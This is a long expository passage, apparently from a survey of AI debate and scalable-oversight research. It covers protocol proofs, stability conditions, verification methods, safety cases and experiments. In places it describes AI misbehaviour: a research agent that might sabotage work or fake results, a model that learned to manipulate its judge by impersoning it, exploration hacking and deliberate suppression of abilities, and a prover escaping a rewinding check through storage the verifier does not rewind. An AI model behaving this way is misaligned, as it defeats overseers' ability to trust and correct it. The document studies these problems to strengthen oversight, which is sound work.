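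For K-Lipschitz instructions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, and they checked a version of this proof with the proof checker Lean. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would reduce both errors to around 1%. The judge needs O(K²) queries per debate. This number doesn't grow with T when K is constant, but the method saves human judgement only if K is much smaller than √T. For the contract, K² alone is about 4,000, while asking about every clause takes 100 queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main motivating example is high-stakes contracts in which every passage matters, and K tends to be large for such tasks.

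Even a constant number of queries can be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million human answers to settle one objection when K = 1. Estimating a probability to within 0.05 takes only about 400 answers, so a more careful proof could probably reduce the number greatly. The theorem shows how the number of human answers grows, but not that it is small enough to be practical.

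### Answers that an AI can't write out

Both versions require an argument that the honest debater can write out in full and people could in principle check step by step. Alice may propose the solution herself, such as a research plan with a justification of each part, and the same protocols then apply to the instructions for checking it. However, the proof assumes that an honest Alice already has a solution with a checkable justification, and doesn't count the time she takes to find it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes doubly-efficient debate as solving a more limited class of problems than unbounded debaters can handle.

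An AI may know things that it can't support with a step-by-step argument. Barnes and Christiano compare this to a physicist who has solved many problems and feels that one approach will be cleaner than another. The feeling may be reliable, but it rests on a pattern across many examples that the physicist can't turn into steps for a layperson. This may be common, since Lechner and colleagues expect AI to surpass people more by learning facts about the world that people haven't than through computing power.

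In these cases doubly-efficient debate loses completeness. An honest Alice can't defend a true answer that she knows only by intuition, so training would discourage her from giving it, and people would not learn it. The protocol remains sound, and so still protects people from false answers, if Bob can still check every step of any argument a dishonest Alice writes out.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post about the same research, accepts that an AI's intuition is also a computation and can in principle be broken down into simpler steps, but notes that the number of steps may grow enormously. If t steps for the AI correspond to t¹⁰⁰ steps that people can judge, then even 10 steps become 10¹⁰⁰.

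The post therefore considers a recursive debate. Alice first writes the argument in steps that only an AI can judge, Bob challenges one of them, and Alice expands that step into steps that a human can judge. If the argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into another 1,000, Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But she can again claim answers to questions that neither debater can decide. Bob then doesn't know which step to challenge and may have to expand all 1,000, which brings back both the million steps and the obfuscated argument.

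Bob could defend against this by testing whether Alice can solve the kind of problem she relies on. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own choice and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows the factors, so he can prove her wrong if she claims there are none. This test requires problems in which Bob can plant a solution without Alice noticing. The post gives a counterexample, based on a cryptographic hash function, in which it is infeasible to produce any problem together with its solution. The defence therefore doesn't work in general, and a later protocol, prover-estimator debate, instead restricts the arguments Alice may use.

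## Stable arguments as the condition for debate between bounded agents

An obfuscated argument defeats Bob because he has to say which step is wrong. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to estimate how likely each step is to be right, and Alice must then say which of his estimates is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation gives Alice no advantage under these rules, and that honest arguments still win if they aren't too sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of their steps. The protocol dates from 2025, and a revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem.

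### Estimates instead of accusations

Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into q sub-claims, and can break each of these into q more. After d levels, the sub-claims are simple enough for a person to judge. At each level, an agreed rule uses the sub-claims to determine whether the claim above them is true. For example, a claim about a drug might count as true if most of the listed papers support it. Bob, the estimator, supplies probabilities. A number ρ, explained below, limits how delicate an argument may be.

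1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that "yes" is right. The protocol draws an answer at random with Bob's probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she receives 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
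4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's distribution and applies the rule. The result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. If Alice said "too low", she receives the result minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by 1/ρ^k, where k is the number of levels left. If she said "too high", she receives the negative of this amount.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that sub-claim.
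6. When no levels are left, Alice again says in which direction Bob is wrong, and a person judges the sub-claim. She receives the verdict minus Bob's probability, or the negative of this. A fresh copy of Alice supplies the evidence for the person to judge, so she can't adapt it to the course of the debate.

Bob's payoff is always minus Alice's. Step 4 punishes him for contradicting himself, and step 6 for contradicting the human judge.

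Suppose 8 of 12 papers support a drug, and Alice correctly answers that most do. There is one level, and ρ is 4.

| Bob's strategy | Alice's reward from the first draw | From the consistency check | From the human verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Gives the claim 0.2, then tells the truth about the papers | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Gives the claim 0.2, then lies consistently about the papers | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

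Either lie lowers Bob's reward by 0.15. In the last row, he has to give a probability of 0.8 that the majority fails. It fails only if at least two of the eight supporting papers drop out, so the probabilities he gives for each paper dropping out must add up to at least 1.6, an average of at least 0.2 per paper. Alice picks the paper he says is most likely to drop out. In longer debates, the rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so Alice gains more when a lie is exposed than she lost to it earlier.

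### What stability means

The same lie would work for Bob if the claim depended on all 100 steps. He could say that with probability 0.8 exactly one step is wrong, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He would then give each step only a 0.008 probability of being wrong. Alice would earn 0.0125 + 0.008 = 0.0205, less than the 0.0625 she earns against an honest Bob, so Bob would gain by lying about a true claim.

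The stability condition excludes such arguments. Let z be the true answers to the sub-claims and M the rule that combines them. The argument is *ρ-stable* if

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ · ε

for every ε > 0 and every random set of answers z′ in which each single answer differs from the truth with probability at most ε. The errors may be correlated in any way. With 8 of 12 papers in favour, ρ is 4, so if each paper has at most a 5% chance of being misjudged, the verdict is wrong with probability at most 20%. With 100 essential steps, ρ is 100. The original definition used conditional probabilities of the sub-claims, which caused the error in the first version of the theorem.

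Only completeness depends on stability. If Alice knows a true answer but can defend it only with an unstable argument, she loses, because the protocol can't distinguish her argument from a false one of the same form. But she needs only one stable argument, however many unstable ones exist. An honest Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average payoff, even when her argument is unstable and neither of them can judge the sub-claims.

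### Why obfuscation stops paying

In the obfuscated argument with 1,024 steps, exactly one step is wrong. Bob says this too, and gives each step a 1,023/1,024 probability of being correct. His answers are consistent with his view that the conclusion is false, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She must then pick a step and say whether his probability for it is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she gains 1/1,024 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 in the remaining case. Her expected gain is zero, and saying "too high" does no better.

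Bob wins without finding the flaw, because the rules now put the burden of finding it on Alice, and she can't either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare him to a code reviewer, who often can't identify a bug but can say where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

For any Alice, the proof constructs Bob's estimates step by step. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever some simple test that uses Alice's strategy distinguishes his estimates from the true answers by at least δ, on average over questions, he shifts the estimates in the direction the test indicates. A standard result about gradient descent implies that he can make only about 2^q/δ² such shifts. After that, Alice can gain only a small amount from his errors.

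This construction proves that a good Bob of limited size exists, but nobody could carry it out, because each correction uses the true answers, so training has to find him by other means.

### How much computing power each side needs

An honest Alice must be able to answer every sub-claim in her own argument. If she can, and the argument is stable, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. Against a given Alice, Bob needs a circuit of size

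O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²),

where n is the length of the question and each gate may consult a copy of Alice. He can then keep her average payoff below P[Alice is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η. The difficulty of the sub-claims doesn't appear in the formula. If Alice needs ten times as much computation to construct her arguments, Bob's cost rises in proportion, but he never has to solve a problem that she can't.

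However, the computing power is "comparable" only asymptotically. Suppose each claim is a majority of five true sub-claims, which gives ρ = 5/3, and the argument has three levels. If η is 2% of an honest Alice's payoff, the formula without its hidden constant gives about 2 × 10¹¹ times n. A person could judge all 125 sub-claims at the bottom with much less work. With 99 sub-claims per claim, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10⁸⁹. The protocol therefore suits deep arguments with few sub-claims per claim. Even then, η must shrink in proportion to 1/ρ^(d+1), so the bound grows roughly as ρ^(2d). This improves on checking all q^d sub-claims only if ρ is below √q.

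The guarantee applies to Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice commits to her strategy first. This order is necessary because the proof constructs Bob only after her strategy is fixed. In every such approximate equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε over the distribution of questions, provided that two conditions each hold on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. She must be able to answer every sub-claim, and her arguments must be stable. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.02, her accuracy is above 90%, but each condition can fail on at most one question in 12,800. The requirement is this strict because an honest answer earns Alice only 1/256, and she can lose far more in a debate where her argument fails.

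A guarantee that holds on average over questions also allows Alice to be wrong every time on some topic. The payoffs only make it worthwhile for Alice to be right on most questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't claim that the judge can tell who is right in a particular debate. However, if Alice has no stable arguments that she can defend, her average payoff falls below a known threshold, so the trainers can see that training has failed.

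### Choosing what to check at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. In it, Bob gives no estimates and chooses the sub-claim to examine by weighted random sampling.

1. Alice answers the question, breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Under the agreed rule, these answers must imply her claim, or she loses.
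2. Bob calculates how sensitive the argument is to errors. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice breaks this sub-claim down in turn.
4. After d levels, a person judges the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Suppose the claim that most of 99 papers support a modelling assumption is false, so at most 49 do. If Alice says that 66 support it, at least 17 of those 66 statements are lies. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he finds a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4, and ρ is the inverse of this, about 4. If Alice says that only 50 support it, there may be only one lie, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it.

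| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds a lie | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 54 | 5 | 9% | 10.8 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

Alice could exaggerate the support to make her argument look more stable, but she would then have to tell more lies, and Bob would find one sooner.

The calculation in step 2 works for any rule. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims whose answers, if all reversed, would change the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i ≥ 0 such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The *fractional block sensitivity* is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

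ρ = min Σ t_i, subject to Σ_{i ∈ B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

Any 17 of the 66 papers form a sensitive block, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17 ≈ 3.9. Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t_i/Σt. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she lied about form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

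Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. Their definition uses the true answers, but Bob's calculation uses the answers Alice gives, so he can do it without knowing the truth. For a majority vote, the calculation takes one division. It may be hard for a complicated rule with many sub-claims, because there can be nearly 2^q sensitive blocks.

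If Alice's original claim is false, Bob follows a false sub-claim through all d levels with probability at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and three levels, this bound is 1/64, so about 64 debates are enough to expect one in which Alice loses, and 293 raise the chance of catching her at least once to 99%. Each debate uses one human answer. If every step has 99 sub-claims, an honest Alice has to answer only the 297 along one path in each debate, while the full tree has 99³ ≈ 970,000 questions at the bottom.

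The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, it holds for each question separately, so Alice can't safely give wrong answers on a particular topic. Second, honesty is a dominant strategy, with a small qualification for Bob. Whatever the other player does, an honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, and an honest Bob catches any false claim at the stated rate. If Bob knew where Alice had lied, he would do better in a single debate by going straight to the lie, but over enough repetitions a Bob who picks at random almost always wins.

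Both protocols need the agreed rule to connect the sub-claims to the claim correctly. If Alice lists 99 favourable papers and leaves out 200 others, every sub-claim can be true while the conclusion is false. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify whether a breakdown is valid, and let the rule reject any breakdown that is too hard to verify. The rule then also rejects some of Alice's correct arguments.

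### A lower bound for every protocol of this kind

The July revision of prover-estimator debate left open whether stability is necessary. Li and colleagues prove that stability is necessary if the protocol treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose every claim in Alice's d-level tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom all differ. A checker that errs with probability at most ε, whatever people would answer, needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d answers from the judgement oracle. With ρ = 4, three levels and an error rate of 1%, it needs at least 63. Their protocol matches this bound up to a constant factor, so they call the protocol optimal for each argument.

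A majority vote over 50 papers illustrates the proof. If a checker reads m of the 50, there is at least one paper that it reads with probability at most m/50. If people judged that paper differently, the correct verdict would be reversed, but the checker would detect the change with probability at most m/50. The same reasoning at each level of the tree gives ρ^d.

The bound applies even to a checker that sees the whole tree and has an honest Bob's help. But it counts Bob's queries to the oracle together with the judge's, so it doesn't by itself bound human effort. Doubly-efficient debate needs at most one human answer, even for a very sensitive argument. This is consistent with the bound because Bob goes through every step of that argument and predicts the human answers himself. If he can predict them accurately with little compute, an unstable argument may still be practical to check. The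 bound matters more when the full argument is too long for any debater to go through.

A better protocol would have to use some structure in human judgement, such as a reliable connection between the answers to different questions. Li and colleagues doubt that the classical methods would transfer, because applying them would almost require someone to "read the code" of human judgement. They also suggest looking for ways Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

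### A proof and a body of evidence

A mathematical proof in which every step is essential is the worst case. With 1,024 steps, any single step is a sensitive block, so ρ is 1,024. Grouping the steps doesn't help. If Alice splits the proof in half ten times, ρ is 2 at each level and ρ^d is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If she uses 32 groups of 32 steps, ρ^d is 32², which is also 1,024. Adding a second, independent proof doesn't change ρ^d either, because a dishonest Alice can hide one error in each proof, and Bob still has only one chance in 1,024 of picking the step with the error in the proof he examines.

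The protocols therefore save no work on such proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future versions could require machine-checkable proofs (in Lean, for example) for the mathematical parts of an argument and use debate for the rest. This seems sensible because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to sample steps. People would still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended.

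Weighing evidence is more favourable, but its stability depends on the margin. For the same subject and method of reasoning, ρ is about 4 when two thirds of the papers support the conclusion and 50 when a bare majority does. A stable argument can also have a few essential parts. If the prosecution must prove all four elements of a criminal charge, ρ is 4 at that level, and many witnesses may support each element at the level below.

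The factors multiply across the levels of an argument. With ρ = 4 at each of three levels, a 1% chance of error on each bottom-level question can give up to a 64% chance that the final answer is wrong. Stability limits the number of checks Bob needs, but a deep argument can still amplify mistakes that people make consistently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem.

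### How stability compares with a limit on feature correlation

Stability resembles a limit on κ, the asymmetric feature correlation in the Merlin-Arthur theorem. Both restrict cases where many events are individually rare but together cover everything. In the dataset of fish and fruits, each of n fish appears in only one of n single-fish images, but together the fish cover all n images. Similarly, if exactly one of a proof's n essential steps is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each step is wrong with probability 1/n but the proof is certainly wrong. κ is n in the fish example, and ρ is n in the proof example. κ cannot exceed the number of features in an input, and ρ cannot exceed the number of sub-claims of a claim.

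But κ is a property of the data that compares how features cluster in two classes, whereas ρ is a property of an argument and depends only on the rule and the answers. The definition of ρ already allows for every possible correlation between errors, so stability does not assume that sub-claims are independent.

The two assumptions differ more in practice, because nobody knows how to calculate κ for complex data, while Bob can calculate ρ during the debate. If ρ is too high, Alice loses and can try another argument. The debate therefore misses some true answers when the stability assumption fails, whereas a failure of the assumption about κ can make worthless evidence look good.

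### Checking a single prover

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob follows a fixed procedure with some random choices and never needs to know whether a sub-claim is true. A judge with a computer could run this procedure instead, leaving only one AI. This weakens the objection that debate depends on a truthful and equally capable opponent. Other protocols from 2026 are designed without an opponent.

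As Chen and colleagues explain, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check all computations that consult an oracle. Each such protocol therefore needs some further assumption.

Chen and colleagues mainly assume that the result is robust to changes in at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. In one version, the prover lists every oracle query in the computation, with its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents the prover from changing the list after seeing which entries the verifier wants. The prover then proves by standard methods that these answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and compares them with the oracle's answers. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so the probability that all the checks miss them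 is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. For ε = 1%, this takes 200 checks.

Robustness implies stability with ρ of at most about 1/ε, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose a conclusion requires one key document to be authentic and most of 999 other documents to agree, and all 999 do. Reversing the answer about the key document changes the conclusion, so ε must be below 1/1,000 and uniform sampling needs thousands of checks. Yet ρ is only about 3, because Bob would examine the key document a third of the time. But Chen and colleagues' verifier needs only a fixed description of the computation, not a tree of sub-claims, so neither framework covers everything the other does.

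Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against chance errors but helps less against a prover who chooses which answers to falsify. If a task has 1,000 essential questions, one false answer is enough to change the result. If five people answer each question, three false answers to the same question are enough, and three in 5,000 is a smaller fraction than one in 1,000.

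Their other assumption is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, which allows the result to depend on every answer. The prover encodes all its questions in one polynomial and its answers in another. If one answer is wrong, the answer polynomial differs from the correct one at nearly every point, so a single query at a random point almost certainly exposes the error. But the random point usually doesn't correspond to any real question. A database can be extended mathematically to such points, but it is unclear what it would mean to ask a person about one. Chen and colleagues see this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

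### Rewinding and signatures

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) keep the robustness assumption but replace the cryptography with rewinding, which requires the verifier to control the machine that runs the AI prover. The verifier saves the prover's state once the prover has settled its list of answers, asks about one entry, then restores the saved state before asking about another. The prover doesn't remember the earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers to them. The verifier needs on the order of 1/ε oracle queries, and the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

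Guan and colleagues prefer to avoid cryptographic assumptions because AI is putting them under increasing scrutiny. They cite an October 2026 preprint that assumes the AI results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and uses them to derive a faster algorithm for a problem underlying elliptic-curve cryptography.

An experiment with the protocol used the judge from the pixel debate, a network that guesses a digit from six visible pixels. The computation runs this network on many random selections of pixels from the same image and reports whether most of its guesses are a given digit. As the number of guesses grew from 256 to 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80, with an error probability of about one in a trillion. Few queries were enough because about 30% of the guesses would have had to change to alter the result. The prover took about 60 times as long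 as running the computation directly.

The experiment shows that the protocol works. It doesn't show that real tasks are this robust, because Guan and colleagues selected images where the majority was clear. They also note that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling a similar number of guesses. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, or when the computation does more with the answers than count them.

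The protocol's security fails if the prover has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write to a file or send a message to another system has such storage, so the verifier would have to isolate the agent. Restoring a large model many times also takes computation, which the analysis doesn't count.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a protocol that needs neither robustness nor an honest opponent. Whoever answers the oracle's questions signs each answer with a digital signature that the prover can't forge. The prover then gives a short cryptographic proof that it has correctly signed answers to every question and that they lead to the claimed result. This works even if one wrong answer would change the result. The verifier has to trust the signers to sign only genuine answers and to keep their keys secret. The protocol reduces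 the verifier's work, but a task that depends on a million human judgements still requires people to make and sign all of them.

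## Whether trained agents meet the conditions of the proofs

The proofs about debate between bounded agents assume that the players are at or near an equilibrium, that the honest side can defend its answer, and that the judge is right about the last step. To rely on such a proof, developers would have to show that their trained models meet these conditions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe what that would take in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A *safety case* is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The company trains the agent through prover-estimator debate and keeps training it while it works.

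The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the players close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions.
3. Continued training keeps this fraction below some limit ε while the agent is in use.
4. An agent that errs at rate ε can't cause unacceptable harm.

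The first two claims depend on further premises, and a proof about the game can secure only some of them.

| Premise | Can a proof about the game secure it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Players with realistic computing power can be near equilibrium | yes | none |
| Training has settled at a local equilibrium | no | further training brings little extra reward |
| The local equilibrium is close to a global one | no | the models haven't avoided strategies that would earn more |
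| At equilibrium, debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | yes | none |
| Small errors don't change those answers | no | the arguments in this field are stable |
| Examining every argument would lead to the truth | no | step-by-step argument suits the field |
| Human judges have little systematic error | no | trial debates with known answers |
| The model that stands in for human judges copies them faithfully | no | tests of the model, including for deception |

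Buhl and colleagues offer no evidence for stability, and they call the lack of guarantees about exploration a major gap. Stability has since become easier to check, because Li and colleagues' protocol lets Bob calculate it during the debate. The premise about examining every argument is also open to doubt. Prover-estimator debate doesn't penalise a debater who changes the sense of a word from one sub-claim to the next, and a judge who sees only the last sub-claim wouldn't notice the change.

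Claims 3 and 4 do not concern the game. If the agent takes 1,000 actions before the company resets it and 1% of them are bad, it takes ten bad actions on average. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that these are the ten that do the most harm. Ten bad actions may be acceptable if sabotage takes 50, but not if it takes three. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

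### Whether training comes near an equilibrium

The most direct evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which describes training a language model through debate on competition mathematics. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, writes a solution. Bob, the same model with a different prompt, criticises it under a word limit set between 50 and 150. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. The judge stays fixed throughout training, and the researchers use the correct answers only to measure progress.

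Without Bob, Alice learned to manipulate the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him, and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers. Including Bob therefore raised the peak only slightly, and the main benefit was that accuracy stayed close to the peak afterwards instead of collapsing. Some of this may just reflect slower learning, since debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

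To see whether the players had stopped improving, Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of the players cycling through strategies, which Irving and colleagues had feared. This supports the premise about a local equilibrium, but it is weak evidence for a global one, because every opponent came from the same training run and it is possible that none had found the best reply to Alice.

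Bob's plateau seems to have been due more to the judge than to his own ability. When trained on correct labels to say whether a solution was right, he learned to do it reasonably well, but he made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

A judge who can be manipulated is a deeper problem for any argument from equilibrium. In early trials without word limits, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think manipulating the judge is probably the default result of debate training with current models. If so, more training brings the players closer to an equilibrium in which the critic wins whether or not the answer is right. The theorems exclude this by assuming the judge can't be manipulated. Word limits stopped Bob from winning through length, but they also keep him from explaining a subtle error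 properly.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate itself, using questions about long texts. The players were Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The estimator trained on labels that stronger language models gave to the sub-claims, and the prover trained on the outcomes of the debates. Neither learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. Its sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

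Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the protocol, but their conclusion that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale goes too far. Their prover couldn't break down claims coherently, so it didn't meet the theorem's condition for completeness. Training also barely changed it, so the results can't establish where training leads. Guan and Hou themselves list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. Their experiment is one of the few to compare the two roles in the theorem, but it never got near an equilibrium.

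Players who have stopped improving may still be *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding a strategy that training would reward so that training never reinforces it. For example, a model might avoid a counterargument it doesn't want people to know about. One test that Buhl and colleagues propose is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward doesn't fall, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. In small-scale experiments, Brown, Kirch and colleagues made models suppress abilities and found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the recovery of those abilities.

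### Which strengths the experiments compare

The theorems depend on different comparisons between agents. The Merlin-Arthur bound depends on how successful the deceptive role is relative to the helpful one. Prover-estimator debate depends on the relative computing power of the two debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob needs more than Alice, but not vastly more as she gets stronger. Doubly-efficient debate only requires an honest debater who can carry out the whole task. Most experiments vary the gap in ability between debaters and judge, but none of the theorems requires a particular gap, as long as the judge can settle the last step.

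In an early experiment, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see. The debaters, based on GPT-4-Turbo, chose each argument from 16 candidates, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found the same effect after training the debaters, but not in *consultancy*, where one model argues for an answer unopposed. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an AI judge in earlier work had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so Arnesen, Rein and Michael calibrated their own judge before repeating the comparison.

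In both experiments the two debaters became stronger together, so the results cover differences in strength between the debaters and the judge, but can't show what happens when a dishonest debater is stronger than an honest one. The debaters could also help the judge easily, because the judge hadn't read the story and they could quote from it. Kenton et al. (2024) found smaller gains when the judge could see everything relevant.

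In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the reason, using programming and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. A proposer answers the question, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. The last column shows how much the judge's score improved over consultancy. The score gives equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

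| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

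Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said instead of summarising it. With only five pairs, this is a hypothesis. The gap in general ability doesn't explain which pairs gained, since the first pair differs by 8.5 points and gained a lot, while the second differs by 13.2 points and gained nothing. The experiment also doesn't test soundness in the sense of the theorems, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer, so neither model had to play the deceptive role.

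*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared debaters and judges across many models using Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. More generally capable models had higher ratings as judges but about the same ratings as debaters. The debater result is unsurprising, because the same model argued both sides, so any extra skill helped the false side as much as the true one.

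Engels and colleagues use the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points stronger than the first overseer, with models of intermediate strength in between where that helps. The estimate for debate is 51.7%, close to the 50% of debates a judge would get right by tossing a coin, so it is no evidence that debate works across such a gap. The next best of their four games has an estimate of 13.5%, but its baseline is also lower, because random play almost never wins the games other than debate.

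Arcadia Alignment, a research group, came closer to what the theorems need by varying the strength of each debater separately. For every question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scored every combination. They then simulated a stronger player as one who draws n candidates at random and uses the one with the best score. If a solution has rank r among N, where rank N is the best, this player chooses it with probability

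(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the player chooses the top solution about 18% of the time. On programming questions, a proposer that optimised against the judge alone won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, but making the critic stronger made no detectable difference to the proposer's accuracy.

This is only weak evidence that the critic needn't be close to a best response, because the main experiment had just 28 questions, too few to reveal a small effect. Kenton and colleagues also reached a different conclusion in preliminary trials, where critics that didn't learn alongside Alice were no better than no critic. The results may differ because choosing the best of ten solutions gives Alice little opportunity to exploit a fixed critic's mistakes, while long training gives Alice time to learn what the critic overlooks.

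Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 prover-verifier training comes closest to the pairing that α describes, since its helpful and deceptive provers come from the same model family and face a small verifier. But similar models don't necessarily have similar success rates, as the subset-sum dataset shows. Elasky and colleagues also note that this training aims more at reasoning a small verifier can follow than at true conclusions. The later debate experiments target the accuracy of answers or verdicts, but they don't measure α either.

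A judge's accuracy can't replace that measurement, because it is compatible with both a high α and a low one, as is an auditor's measured soundness error. Accuracy can improve because the deceptive side is bad at deceiving. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had to instruct their debaters to stick to their assigned line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position.

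### Judges who make the same mistakes

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct judges who start with a false belief. They wrote true and false claims about ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong general idea. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims in three short turns each.

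The accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, it didn't change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate corrected some false beliefs, but the judges ended up only a little better than chance. On a different question about the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

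Language models were less consistent as judges. Without an induced prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Most other settings showed no comparable gain. These error rates don't carry over directly to the theorems about recursive debate, because the judges ruled on whole debates, while the theorems require a verdict on only one small sub-claim, which should be easier. The results do show that a judge's prior beliefs can persist through a debate.

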